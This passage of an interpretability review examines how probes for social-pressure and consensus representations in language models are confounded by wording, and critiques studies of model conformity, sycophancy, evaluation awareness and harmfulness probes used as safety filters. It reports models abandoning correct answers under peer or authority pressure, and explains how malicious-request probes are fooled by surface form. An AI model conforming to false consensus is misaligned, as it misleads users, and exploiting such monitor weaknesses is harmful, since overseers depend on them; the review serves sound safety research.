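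A probe that detects only phrases such as "everyone agrees" is not good enough once the wording changes. If it monitored a group of models exchanging answers, it would miss a bare list of six identical votes, which is how many conformity experiments present the peers' view to the model. Relying on the phrase is even riskier if the people or models producing the text could benefit from avoiding it.

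The proxy defence also fails for claims about the model itself. Carrying information about something is a weak property, since almost everything is correlated with something else. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed but doesn't represent the ink to someone navigating with it. On Yetman's account, a state counts as a representation if it carries the information, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A probe's accuracy bears only on the first condition, and if cue and content always varied together in the data, accuracy doesn't settle which of the two the information was about.

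Predicting conformity is perhaps the worst use for a cue probe, because the probe can give a higher score to text that produces less conformity. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, it would probably have scored the organiser's one-sentence statement of unanimity above the list of votes, although the list produced more conformity.

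## What have probes trained on social-pressure wording found?

Researchers who look for social pressure inside a model usually compare its activations on two versions of a prompt, one with the pressure and one without. The examples are therefore labeled by whether the prompt contains pressure, not by whether the model conformed. These studies have found clearly different activations for the two versions, but none has shown that the difference represents consensus rather than just the wording that conveys it.

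### Three models that agree on a wrong answer

The most thorough of these studies is Kumarappan and Mujoo's *Not Just RLHF* (2026). They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 multiple-choice humanities questions, all of which it answered correctly with a probability above 0.8 when shown the question alone. In the pressured version, three named models each argued for the same wrong answer, and the prompt ended with a statement that all three agreed. They then applied the difference-of-means recipe to the two versions. But the pressured prompts also contain three model names, three arguments and several mentions of a wrong letter, so the direction reflects all of these too. A pair like "Everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" and "The bridge is safe" isolates the consensus wording much better.

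Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments with the closing line give some idea of how much the other ingredients matter. They removed the names and the statement of agreement, leaving three unlabelled arguments, and tried different closing lines. For each line, they measured the share of questions on which the activation at layer 25 was closer to the centre for the wrong answer than to the centre for the right one, and used this share as a stand-in for the rate of wrong answers.

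| Closing line | After three arguments | With no arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.75% | – |
| "The correct answer is X" | 69.75% | 64.00% |
| "There is widespread agreement that the answer is X" | 67.75% | 35.50% |
| "Experts agree the answer is X" | 71.75% | – |
| "All three perspectives above agree the answer is X" | 81.00% | – |
| "Three models agree the answer is X" | – | 30.25% |
| "3 out of 3 sources say the answer is X" | 82.25% | – |
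| "100 out of 100 sources say the answer is X" | 64.75% | – |

Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the jury works mainly by asserting a consensus, because the line about all three perspectives raised the share by 45 points. However, "The correct answer is X", which doesn't mention agreement, raised it by 34 points. "Widespread agreement" did no better than this bare assertion after the three arguments, and far worse without them. This fits Hu and Qu's finding that a repeated wrong answer is effective even without a speaker.

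The strongest lines matched what the model could see. "3 out of 3" beat "100 out of 100" by 17.5 points, despite describing a smaller consensus. Kumarappan and Mujoo take this to mean that the model responds to how plausible the claim is in its context. If so, a probe that detected only agreement phrases would give similar scores to lines with quite different effects.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also examined individual features with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Four features became more active under every kind of jury pressure, and the texts that activated them most followed the pattern "all three agree". When they tested that pattern in isolation with short artificial texts, only one of the four features responded as expected.

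This is evidence against the simplest version of the phrase explanation, because a detector for "all three agree" should respond to the phrase wherever it occurs. But it is weak evidence that the features detect consensus content, partly because there are only four of them. The other three features may respond only to the whole scene of several speakers backing one answer, or to something incidental about the layout of a jury prompt.

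### A physician's hint

A narrower contrast leaves less room for incidental differences between prompts. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) followed medical exam questions with a hint that a certain person thought the answer was, say, B. The person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician, but the hint gave the same wrong letter in each case. The physician's hint cut accuracy from roughly 60 per cent to 15 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, 29 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 34 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Hints from less qualified people reduced accuracy less. The study tested one person's authority rather than a consensus, but the same method could be used to study consensus.

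For each question $q$, they subtracted the activation under the student's hint from the activation under the physician's:

$$v^{(q)} = h_q^{\text{physician}} - h_q^{\text{student}}$$

The two prompts differ only in how they describe the person. When a less qualified person gave the hint, adding $v^{(q)}$ to the activation lowered accuracy towards the level seen with the physician. Adding the average of these vectors over all questions had a negligible effect. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the model has no general "trust more" direction and that the signal is specific to each question.

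A second version of the test supports this conclusion less well. Its vectors were the activation with a hint minus the activation without one, and they were added to prompts that contained no hint. The vectors for individual questions changed 63 to 82 per cent of the answers to the hinted letter, while the average vector changed at most 7 per cent, no more than a random one. But the hinted letter varies from question to question, so averaging largely cancels it, and a "trust more" direction would have nothing to act on in a prompt without a hint. The comparison between physician and student avoids this problem because both prompts contain the hint. However, it tests only one layer and the last token, and a general signal could have acted at an earlier layer or token.

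The result suggests that a difference-of-means consensus probe could separate pressured from neutral prompts very well and still miss the part of the activation that changes the answer, if that part differs from question to question.

### Probes that follow the answer

Both studies also trained probes to predict the correct answer letter from prompts without pressure, then applied them to prompts with pressure. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Joswin and colleagues describe this as erasure of the correct answer. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's study, accuracy at the final layer fell to 18.75 per cent with the named jury.

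Aliasing is a simpler explanation, as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals. The model answered these questions correctly without pressure, so the correct letter was also the letter it was about to give. A probe that learned to predict the upcoming answer would score below chance once the model switched, even if the correct answer remained in the activations. Joswin and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe, but they trained it on the same pressure-free prompts, so it had the same ambiguity.

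Ni and Zou had a similar problem using a lens instead of a trained probe. They had a coordinator tell the model which letter to report regardless of its own answer, so the reported letter was known to differ from the model's own. At a layer fixed in advance, the lens ranked the model's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. They took this as a sign that answer letters were the wrong thing to read, so they read the unstated middle step of each question instead.

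### Whether kinds of pressure share a direction

Some researchers have compared the directions for different kinds of pressure to learn whether the same mechanism makes models give in to all of them. Zhang and Chen (2026) argue in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* that one mechanism does. Across 15 models, those that gave in more often to one authoritative user also tended to give in more often to three agreeing agents ($R^2$ = 0.31, p = 0.03). Zhang and Chen then plotted activations from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM3-8B in two dimensions. In each plot, the shift from neutral to authority prompts made an acute angle with the shift from neutral to consensus prompts, and they infer a shared "compliance subspace".

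An acute angle is weak evidence, because three points always form a triangle with at least two acute angles. Measuring both shifts from the same neutral prompts makes one at the neutral corner more likely still. Suppose each kind of prompt leaves its own unrelated trace in the activations, so that the vectors $a$, $c$ and $n$ for authority, consensus and neutral are perpendicular and equally long. Then

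$$\cos(a-n,\; c-n) = \frac{\lVert n \rVert^2}{2\lVert n \rVert^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

which is an angle of 60 degrees, even though authority and consensus have nothing in common. In InternLM3-8B, the authority shift ran mainly along one axis of the plot and the consensus shift mainly along the other, which looks more like two directions than one.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), by contrast, suggests that different types of pressure act through different internal pathways. For one mode of sycophancy, the associated attention heads were most active in emotional personal scenarios, but the associated part of the residual stream had its largest causal effect under group pressure. So the answer may depend on which component a researcher examines.

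### The fruit vote

The best-known argument for separate mechanisms comes from Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. To distinguish normative from informational influence, they chose a question with no correct answer, whether a group of 20 should display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt told the model that it privately preferred, for example, an apple, and that the people it had asked all preferred a banana. The model then cast one vote. The conformity rate was the share of 120 votes that followed the peers, averaged over versions with the two fruits swapped. This rate measures how often the model abandoned a preference the prompt had assigned to it, which may differ from abandoning an answer of its own.

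Bito and colleagues then changed the social setting by changing a sentence or two.

| What the prompt stated | Where the sentence stood | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|---|
| The ballot is public, not secret | System prompt | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5, Llama-3.1-70B |
| The vote will count in a performance review | Start of the user prompt | The same four and GPT-5.1 |
| The peers are regular teammates, not one-off collaborators | Just before the peers' opinions | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5.1 |
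| The peers have seen the room and noted its colour and lighting | Just before the peers' opinions | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5.1, Llama-3.1-70B |

Llama-3.1-8B didn't respond to any of the four. Llama-3.1-70B already followed its peers in every public vote, so the prospect of working with them again could not raise its rate further. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a public ballot but responded strongly to the performance review. These results show that a model's vote can depend on who will see it, even when the peers' opinions stay the same. The votes don't establish whether the model is seeking acceptance or just continuing the text as a person in that setting would.

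For the internal comparison, Bito and colleagues took activations from Llama-3.1-70B just before the first token of its reply. At each layer $l$ they computed one difference vector for the public ballot and another for the well-informed peers:

$$\Delta h_l = h_l^{\text{with}} - h_l^{\text{without}}$$

The cosine similarity between the normative and informational conformity vectors was negative up to about layer 25 and rose sharply in the last five layers. This suggests that the two kinds of conformity may have different representations in the earlier layers but share the final output processing.

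Bito and colleagues pair each manipulation with its own "without" version, which avoids Zhang and Chen's problem of a shared baseline. But the labels still come from the prompt, regardless of how the model then voted. The vectors therefore compare prompts, although Bito and colleagues introduce the idea as a comparison of states in which conformity does and does not occur.

### Different sentences or different mechanisms

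The two manipulations differ in wording and position. The sentences about names, votes and visibility are in the system prompt, while those about a room, a wall and lighting are in the user prompt, much closer to the reply. Either difference could make the vectors dissimilar.

A small calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose both manipulations activate exactly the same conformity mechanism, which adds a vector $m$ of length 1, and each sentence also leaves a trace of length 3 that is perpendicular to $m$. If the two traces are unrelated, the cosine between the difference vectors is

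$$\frac{1 + 0}{1 + 9} = 0.1$$

If the traces have a cosine of −0.2, the overall cosine becomes $(1 - 1.8)/10 = -0.08$, which is negative even though the mechanism is identical.

The rise in similarity over the last five layers is also ambiguous. The prompt requires the reply to be a JSON object, so the first token is presumably an opening brace whichever fruit the model votes for. Late layers mostly prepare the next token, so the similarity there may reflect the format of the reply much more than the decision to follow anyone.

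A paraphrase control could separate wording from meaning. It would need perhaps twenty wordings of the public-ballot contrast and twenty of the informed-peers contrast, with each appearing equally often in the system prompt and the user prompt. The simplest test compares vectors from two wordings of the same contrast. If two ways of announcing a public ballot produce vectors as dissimilar as those for a public ballot and informed peers, the original result reflects differences in wording.

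Averaging over many wordings makes it easier to tell whether two manipulations share a mechanism. In the example above, averaging over twenty wordings with unrelated traces shrinks the squared length of the trace from 9 to 0.45. The cosine between the two averaged vectors then rises from 0.1 to $1/1.45$, or about 0.69, if the mechanism is shared, and stays near zero if the manipulations have nothing in common beyond their wording.

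A low cosine after averaging would still not establish two mechanisms of conformity, because a model could represent public ballots and informed peers differently without conforming to anyone. Llama-3.1-8B offers an easy check, since it did not respond to either manipulation. If its difference vectors show the same pattern of similarity across layers, the pattern probably has little to do with conformity. Establishing two mechanisms would require labels based on the model's response.

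### How to read a decoy control

An independent researcher wrote 50 pairs of prompts and trained logistic-regression probes for social pressure on two very small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. One prompt in each pair asked about a decision neutrally, and the other added an endorsement from a source such as a teacher, an elder, a group of peers or the community, so only some of the pairs involved consensus. The study was reported in an unreviewed forum post, which the forum's automated filter rejected. It provides little evidence about language models in general, but it is a useful exercise in reading controls.

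In GPT-2 Small, the probes were 80 to 97 per cent accurate, depending on the layer. With shuffled labels, they scored 46 to 64 per cent. The probes were then tested on decoys that mentioned the same person without an endorsement. For example, "My uncle, who became a doctor, said this is fine" became "I have an uncle who became a doctor". In layers 0 to 4, the probes classified 56 to 84 per cent of the decoys as pressured. In layers 7 to 11, they classified 46 to 54 per cent as pressured. The paper interprets this as close to chance, and therefore as a sign that these later layers don't simply respond to the mention of an authority figure.

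None of the decoys contains pressure, so a probe for pressure should label almost none of them as pressured. A rate of 50 per cent means false alarms on half of them. Fifty per cent is the wrong standard here because it is what guessing achieves on a test set with equal numbers of both classes, and the decoys all belong to one class.

The proper comparison is with false alarms on ordinary neutral prompts. When the two classes are equally large,

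$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{false alarm rate} + \text{miss rate})$$

so the false alarm rate can be at most twice the error rate. In a test on unfamiliar topics, the probes at layers 7 and 8 averaged 96 per cent accuracy, which limits false alarms on neutral prompts to about 8 per cent. On decoys the rate was roughly six times that limit or more. With 50 decoys, sampling error could move a rate of 50 per cent by about 14 points either way, which is nowhere near enough to close the gap.

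Suppose a probe's score is $\alpha p + \beta e$, where $p$ is $+1$ if the prompt mentions the person and $-1$ if not, and $e$ is $+1$ if the prompt contains an endorsement and $-1$ if not. A pressured prompt then scores $\alpha + \beta$, a neutral one $-\alpha - \beta$ and a decoy $\alpha - \beta$. If about half of the decoys fall on each side of the cut-off at zero, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, so the probes may have given the mention of the person as much weight as the endorsement. The decoys may also have confused the probes for other reasons, such as being plain statements where the neutral prompts were questions. Neither explanation supports the claim that the probes detect pressure. Probes on the later layers did better than those on the early ones, but they did not pass the test.

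All the figures come from single runs, and one control shows how noisy they can be. At layer 1 of Pythia-160M, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 80 per cent. The author suggests this was chance, because the test set had only about 15 prompts, which is plausible. Guessing gets at least 12 of 15 right about 1.8 per cent of the time, so if the twelve layers were independent, at least one would score that high in roughly one experiment out of five. Repeating the training with different random splits would show which differences between layers are stable.

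The study also did not test pressure phrasings that were absent from training, as the author acknowledges. Its test on unfamiliar topics does not show how the probes would handle new phrasings, because the same kinds of endorsement recur from topic to topic. The layer 0 probe, for example, was 92 per cent accurate on unfamiliar topics but classified 84 per cent of the decoys as pressured.

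## How should the neutral controls be written?

The usual neutral control for "Everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" is "The bridge is safe." Both sentences make the same claim about the bridge, so a probe can't separate them by topic. But the phrase "everyone agrees that" predicts the label perfectly and makes every consensus text three words longer than its control. Better controls remove such cues so that reported agreement is, as nearly as possible, the only difference between the classes.

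### Pairs that differ only in telltale words

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used closely matched pairs to look for a different concept, whether a model registers that someone is testing it. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. The prompts in each pair shared a task and differed only in framing, for example "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They computed a difference-of-means direction from these pairs at each layer of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

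They justify this choice by arguing that the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features, because style, length and topic are the same within each pair. They also note that the direction works on prompts quite unlike the 16 pairs. It distinguished questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, whereas random directions stayed near 0.5.

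Matching controls for unrelated features, but the words that signal evaluation always accompany the evaluation framing. The 16 pairs therefore can't distinguish a representation of being tested from a representation of those words. The result on MASK is better evidence, since presumably few of its questions mention an AI evaluator, but the prompts in that comparison aren't matched. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark prompts and user messages differ in topic, style and length.

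One of their results suggests that these differences matter. In Nemotron3-49B, they averaged the probe's score over all tokens and set a cut-off using user messages and two other benchmarks, one on school mathematics and one on common misconceptions. On MASK, the scores came out in the opposite order, though a signal for being tested shouldn't reverse from one test to another.

### A neutral phrase of the same length

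A neutral control works better if it includes a phrase with the same length and grammar as the consensus phrase. "Erin writes that the bridge is safe" has seven words, like its consensus counterpart, and also reports someone's opinion. The probe then can't distinguish the two by length, the word "that", or the presence of a reported opinion.

Irrelevant text can affect a model's answers. In Hu and Qu's experiments, models abandoned 19.7 per cent of their correct answers after six neutral reminder lines that suggested no answer, almost twice as many as after a simple request to double-check. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses separate baselines, one in which the user adds a neutral line and one in which the user adds nothing. A consensus probe needs both. If its score is much higher with the neutral line than with no added line, it is responding partly to the presence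 of an added phrase.

A neutral control can be padded to match the length of a long consensus phrase. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) words the same numerical estimate from another participant in several ways. The plain message has 7 words, a confident one 15 and a hedged one 19. A 21-word message adds only that the participant was doing the same task that day, which lengthens the message without making the participant sound more or less sure.

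No phrase is neutral in every respect. Hu and Qu put different short prefixes before six identical assertions of a wrong answer. With no prefix, two models abandoned 97.0 per cent of their correct answers. Prefixes attributing the assertions to "a person" or "a database" lowered this to 91.5 and 85.3 per cent respectively, and an unrelated random string lowered it to 52.0 per cent. If every neutral text in a probe's training data named the same source, the probe's direction would partly reflect the absence of that source. Using many different neutral phrases avoids this.

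A control can also change one word of the original sentence instead of using a neutral phrase. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compares questions that end in "right?" with the same questions ending in "maybe?". The equivalent here would be to compare "Everyone agrees that the bridge is safe" with "Someone agrees that the bridge is safe". Since "agrees" occurs in both, it can't predict the label, but "everyone" still does.

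### Decoys

Decoys contain the phrase "everyone agrees" but report no consensus, so the phrase alone doesn't determine the label. A writer can negate the phrase ("Not everyone agrees that the bridge is safe"), quote it ("The editor cut the words 'everyone agrees' from the bridge report"), or apply it to something other than a claim ("Everyone agrees to meet at noon").

Adding decoys to the training data doesn't necessarily fix the probe. In the two-feature model, where the activation is $(3c, z)$ for cue $c$ and content $z$, suppose half of the neutral texts are decoys. The consensus texts still average $(3, 1)$, but the neutral texts now average $(0, -1)$. The difference of means is $(3, 2)$, and with the cut-off halfway between the averages the score is

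$$s = 9c + 2z - 4.5$$

A decoy scores 2.5, so the probe still labels it as consensus. The example in which the engineers signed off on the bridge without using the phrase scores −11.5, so the probe still labels it as neutral. As before, a classifier that maximizes the gap between the classes avoids both errors by putting all its weight on content.

Real decoys have their own markers. If every decoy contains "not", the probe can learn to detect "everyone agrees" without "not". The remedy is to mix the kinds of decoy and to put negation into some consensus texts too, as in "Nobody disputes that the bridge is safe". Decoys should also have the same form as the other texts. In the GPT-2 study, the decoys were statements but the neutral prompts were questions.

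Results from truth probes suggest that negated decoys should be interpreted with some care. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, and recovered only in the middle layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) found the same reversal in the base versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, with statements about cities and countries. The probe apparently tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After fine-tuning, it ranked the negated statements correctly.

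A consensus probe might score "Not everyone agrees" highly because the model hasn't yet combined "not" with the rest of the sentence at the probed layer. It would still be a poor content probe at that layer, but a probe on a later layer could do better. Quoted decoys and decoys about plans don't depend on a "not", so researchers should report results for each kind of decoy separately at each layer.

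### Harmless requests in a harmful form

The most extensive test with decoy-like texts concerns probes for malicious requests. These probes are of interest as safety filters because they need little compute, and they usually classify test data from their own datasets almost perfectly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained them on last-layer activations at the final prompt token, using collections of malicious requests and ordinary instructions.

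Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the malicious requests with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these new requests as benign. Across three models, four malicious datasets and two benign ones, the probes did so for only 8 to 37 per cent of them. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machines that the researchers mainly used.

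In another step, GPT-4o reworded the cleaned requests so that they no longer had the form of the originals. The table gives the probes' accuracy when the benign training data came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. For the last two columns, accuracy is the share of requests that the probe called benign. (The paper's wording is inconsistent on this point, but the rewording experiment makes sense only on this reading.)

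| Model | Malicious dataset | Original test data | Cleaned | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

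Individual words also caused false alarms. XSTest includes harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of them as harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned instructional patterns and trigger words rather than harmfulness. When they plotted the activations, cleaned and original requests lay close together, as expected if a request's form moves the activation further than its harmfulness does.

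The low accuracy on cleaned requests is strong evidence that form matters a great deal. The recovery after rewording is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that labels every unfamiliar text benign would also do well on the reworded requests. This is a real possibility, since Wang and colleagues also found that probes recognised between 0 and 43 per cent of the requests in malicious datasets they had not been trained on, depending on the model and the data.

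A set of harmful requests reworded in the same way would settle the matter. The experiment covers harmful requests in their usual form and harmless requests in both that form and a new one, but not harmful requests in a new form. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were malicious, the models recognised at least 96.5 per cent of the malicious ones. That suggests the models have the relevant information, but they were asked only about the original requests, not the cleaned ones.

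### Consensus without the stock phrases

For consensus, the corresponding texts report agreement without the usual phrases, such as "everyone agrees". They test whether such a phrase is necessary to raise the probe's score, while decoys test whether it is sufficient.

Neutral controls are harder to write than decoys, because people trying to express consensus in varied ways tend to reuse the same few words. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that handle images as well as text, lists four wordings of social pressure. Two begin with "Everyone", one with "The consensus among my colleagues" and one with "Most people". Their length would also distinguish them, since they have 8 to 11 words without the answer itself, while the study's four plain statements ("The answer is", "It's" and so on) have 1 to 4.

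*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) aimed to build the pressure into the question instead of stating it up front, and paired each question with a version without pressure. Its example of social consensus still starts with "Everyone in my research group agrees". Such wording works for putting pressure on a model, but a probe trained on it could score very well by detecting a few words.

Automatic labels for a model's features have the same ambiguity. Neuronpedia, a public database of such features, lists two machine-written explanations for one feature of GPT-2 Small. One is that it responds to phrases about agreement or shared beliefs, and the other is that it responds to the word "consensus". Texts that use the word to report agreement fit both explanations.

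A more reliable approach is to describe events from which the reader has to infer the agreement, as in "Nine of the ten engineers signed off on the bridge" or "Ana asked each engineer in turn, and heard the same verdict ten times". *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this approach for a different concept. Its short stories avoid naming the category the probe should detect, and they vary the phrasing and the characters.

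Rewording the consensus texts can create new cues. If many of them count people, numbers will predict consensus, so the neutral texts need numbers too ("Nine of the ten engineers started work in May").

### Crossing cue and content

A full crossed design contains equal numbers of all four combinations of cue and content. In the two-feature model, the consensus texts are then at $(3, 1)$ and $(-3, 1)$, and the neutral texts at $(3, -1)$ and $(-3, -1)$. The averages are

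$$\mu_1 = (0, 1), \qquad \mu_0 = (0, -1)$$

so the difference of means is $(0, 2)$, which points in the direction $(0, 1)$. The probe gives the cue no weight and gets all four kinds of text right. The size of each feature no longer matters either. With activations $(\alpha c, \beta z)$ the result is $(0, 2\beta)$, so the researcher doesn't need to know how strongly the model registers the phrase.

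Penalised logistic regression gives the same direction. Every text has a counterpart with the same label and the opposite cue, so reversing the sign of the cue's weight leaves the loss unchanged. The loss has only one minimum, so the weight must be zero there.

This calculation has a counterpart in real activations. *Truth is Universal* (2024) crossed truth with negation, training on equal numbers of statements from each topic in affirmative and negated versions. One of the two directions it found separated true from false statements in both versions, with AUROCs close to one. The other direction's AUROC was close to one for affirmative statements and close to zero for negated ones. Training on affirmative statements alone could not have distinguished the two directions.

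The controls should cross the label with wording as well as with scenario. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes for three properties of a user's request, such as whether answering it requires outside information. Half of their training data came from scenarios that each contained one request for every combination of the three properties, so the scenario could not predict the labels, but particular words still could. On ordinary test requests, the probes got all three properties right 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of the time. On 220 requests with misleading wording, this fell to between 58.2 and 62.3 per cent. One of these requests stated that a report titled "Current Stock" listed 44 cables, then asked how many it listed. The title suggests a need for live data, although the answer is in the request.

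Choo and colleagues' procedure for checking the misleading requests is worth copying. One language model wrote the requests, and another labelled them without seeing the intended labels. The researchers kept only the requests that passed this check and finalized the set before testing any probe on it.

### Exam questions and chat messages

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the form of a prompt independently of its purpose. Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness to distinguish benchmark questions from users' messages. Benchmark questions have a rigid layout, often with lettered options, so a probe could detect the layout rather than whether the prompt is a test.

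Devbunova assembled four sets of prompts. The first was benchmark questions from three standard tests, and the second was chat messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The third was deployment prompts in benchmark form, which a language model made by rewriting the ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The fourth was evaluation prompts in casual form, which were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

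The benchmark questions were initially longer than the chat messages, with median lengths of 248 and 113 characters. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of chat messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One version was trained only on benchmark questions and chat messages, and the other was trained on all four sets. The table shows the share of each set that the probes at layer 24 classified as evaluation.

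| Prompts | Trained on two sets | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions (evaluation) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines (evaluation) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages (deployment) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions (deployment) | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on two sets almost always followed the layout, and results at other layers were nearly the same. Rewriting chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was not just responding to formality.

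It is less clear that the probe trained on all four sets had learned evaluation context. The labels depend on where a prompt came from, which its text may not show. For example, the opening line of a casual dialogue doesn't look like a test, while a multiple-choice question does, even if it started out as a user's request. So some of the first probe's errors may be reasonable given the text. Devbunova describes the MuTual prompts as only an approximation.

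The four sets also differ in more than the two crossed variables, because three came from different sources and a language model rewrote the fourth. If the activations form four tight clusters whose centres don't lie in one plane, a linear probe can split them two against two in any way, including ways that mean nothing. A useful check would be to train a probe to separate benchmark questions and chat messages from the other two sets. In the two-feature model, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right on this split. If a probe on real activations classified nearly all the examples correctly, the success of the probe trained on all four sets would be weak evidence of a shared evaluation signal.

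### A four-cell item set

The cue and the content are easier to vary independently for consensus than for evaluation, because a writer can make both explicit in the text. The following set varies them for a single claim.

| | Many people hold the view | No report that anyone holds it |
|---|---|---|
| With "everyone agrees" | "Everyone agrees by now that the bridge is safe." | "Everyone agrees to check that the bridge is safe." |
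| Without it | "All inspectors have reported that the bridge is safe." | "All inspectors must ensure that the bridge is safe." |

All four sentences have nine words and end in "that the bridge is safe". Each begins with a word that covers a whole group, so "everyone" and "all" don't predict the label. "Everyone agrees" and "inspectors" each occur once in each column.

A probe could still separate the columns by detecting tasks, because both sentences on the right describe one. Other sets should use a different right-hand column, such as "Not everyone agrees yet that the bridge is safe" and "One inspector has reported that the bridge is safe". These sentences also have nine words, but they report opinions rather than tasks. The first contains "not" and the second lacks a word like "all", but a probe that relied on either of these differences, or on detecting tasks, would do badly on the other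 sets.

### What else to balance

A simple rule shows which other features matter. Suppose each feature $f$ of a text, such as its length or the presence of "not", adds its own vector $u_f$ to the activation in proportion to its value. The difference of means is then

$$w = \sum_f (\bar f_1 - \bar f_0)\, u_f$$

where $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_0$ are the feature's average values in the consensus and neutral texts. If "not" occurs in half of the neutral texts and in no consensus text, the probe's direction contains $-\tfrac{1}{2}u_{\text{not}}$. A researcher can calculate these averages before running any model, and should rewrite texts until the differences are close to zero for every feature except content.

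| Feature | How it comes to predict consensus | A text that helps balance it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the claim | Writers tend to pick well-known facts | "Everyone agrees that Cairo is in Peru" |
| Absolute words | "All" and "everyone" describe unanimity | "I am absolutely convinced that the bridge is safe" as a neutral text |
| Verbs of saying | Somebody has to express the shared view | "Erin says that the bridge is safe" as a neutral text |
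| Sentiment | Agreement sounds pleasant | "The whole village thinks the bridge is a death trap" |
| Length | The consensus phrase adds words | A neutral phrase with as many words |

Using the same claim in all four cells prevents its truth from predicting the label. False claims are still worth including, because a model may process agreement on them differently and because conformity does the most harm when the claim is false. Each item set can appear twice, once with "Cairo is in Egypt" and once with "Cairo is in Peru". Doing the same with "safe" and "unsafe" controls for most of the sentiment.

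The writer's style is harder to measure. If a person writes the consensus texts and a language model writes the neutral ones, a probe can learn to tell the writers apart. Every writer, human or machine, should therefore produce all four cells. A language model's habits can also change a probe's results considerably. In some of Devbunova's rewritten prompts, the model had filled in answers without being asked. After Devbunova removed these, the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe classified as evaluation rose from 55 to 70 per cent to 94 to 95 per cent.

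Using more than one writer also shows whether a result depends on a particular script. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a behavioural study without probes, two people independently wrote six pressure messages each. Three small models gave way less often to these messages than to the study's standard script, by averages of 13.2, 22.3 and 29.0 percentage points. For one model, the rates for individual messages ranged from 22.2 points below the standard script's rate to 8.3 points above it. A probe trained on a single script could likewise reflect that script's peculiarities.

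Equal averages are enough for a difference-of-means probe if features simply add up. They are not always enough for logistic regression, because texts near the decision boundary influence the fit, so it makes sense to check the balance among those texts too.

### Which token to read

A probe on the token "agrees" can do well just by recognising that token. Researchers should therefore read the activation at a later token that is the same in all the texts. In the item set, they could use the full stop after "safe". In a chat prompt, they could use the last token, which is usually a fixed marker that opens the model's turn.

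This also provides a check on the texts. Before the first layer, the vector for the final full stop contains nothing about the preceding words, although in some models, including GPT-2, it also encodes the full stop's position. If all texts have the same number of tokens, a probe on these vectors must perform at chance. If it does better, the texts differ in length or in the token the probe reads.

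Averaging over all tokens loses this advantage because the average includes the vectors for "everyone" and "agrees". It also gives the phrase more weight in short texts than in long ones.

The probe can still detect the phrase when it reads a later token that the consensus and control prompts share, because that token's activation can encode that the phrase occurred earlier. Devbunova's probes and those of Wang and colleagues read the last token and still followed the form of the prompt.

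The choice of token can also change which layers seem to carry the signal. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens in Nemotron3-49B, the scores were reversed from the middle layers onward, with an AUROC of about 0.3. At the last token, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance after that. They don't know why this model differs from the other five. A researcher should therefore choose the token before seeing any scores, or report the results for every token tried.

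## How should a probe be tested on wording it has not seen?

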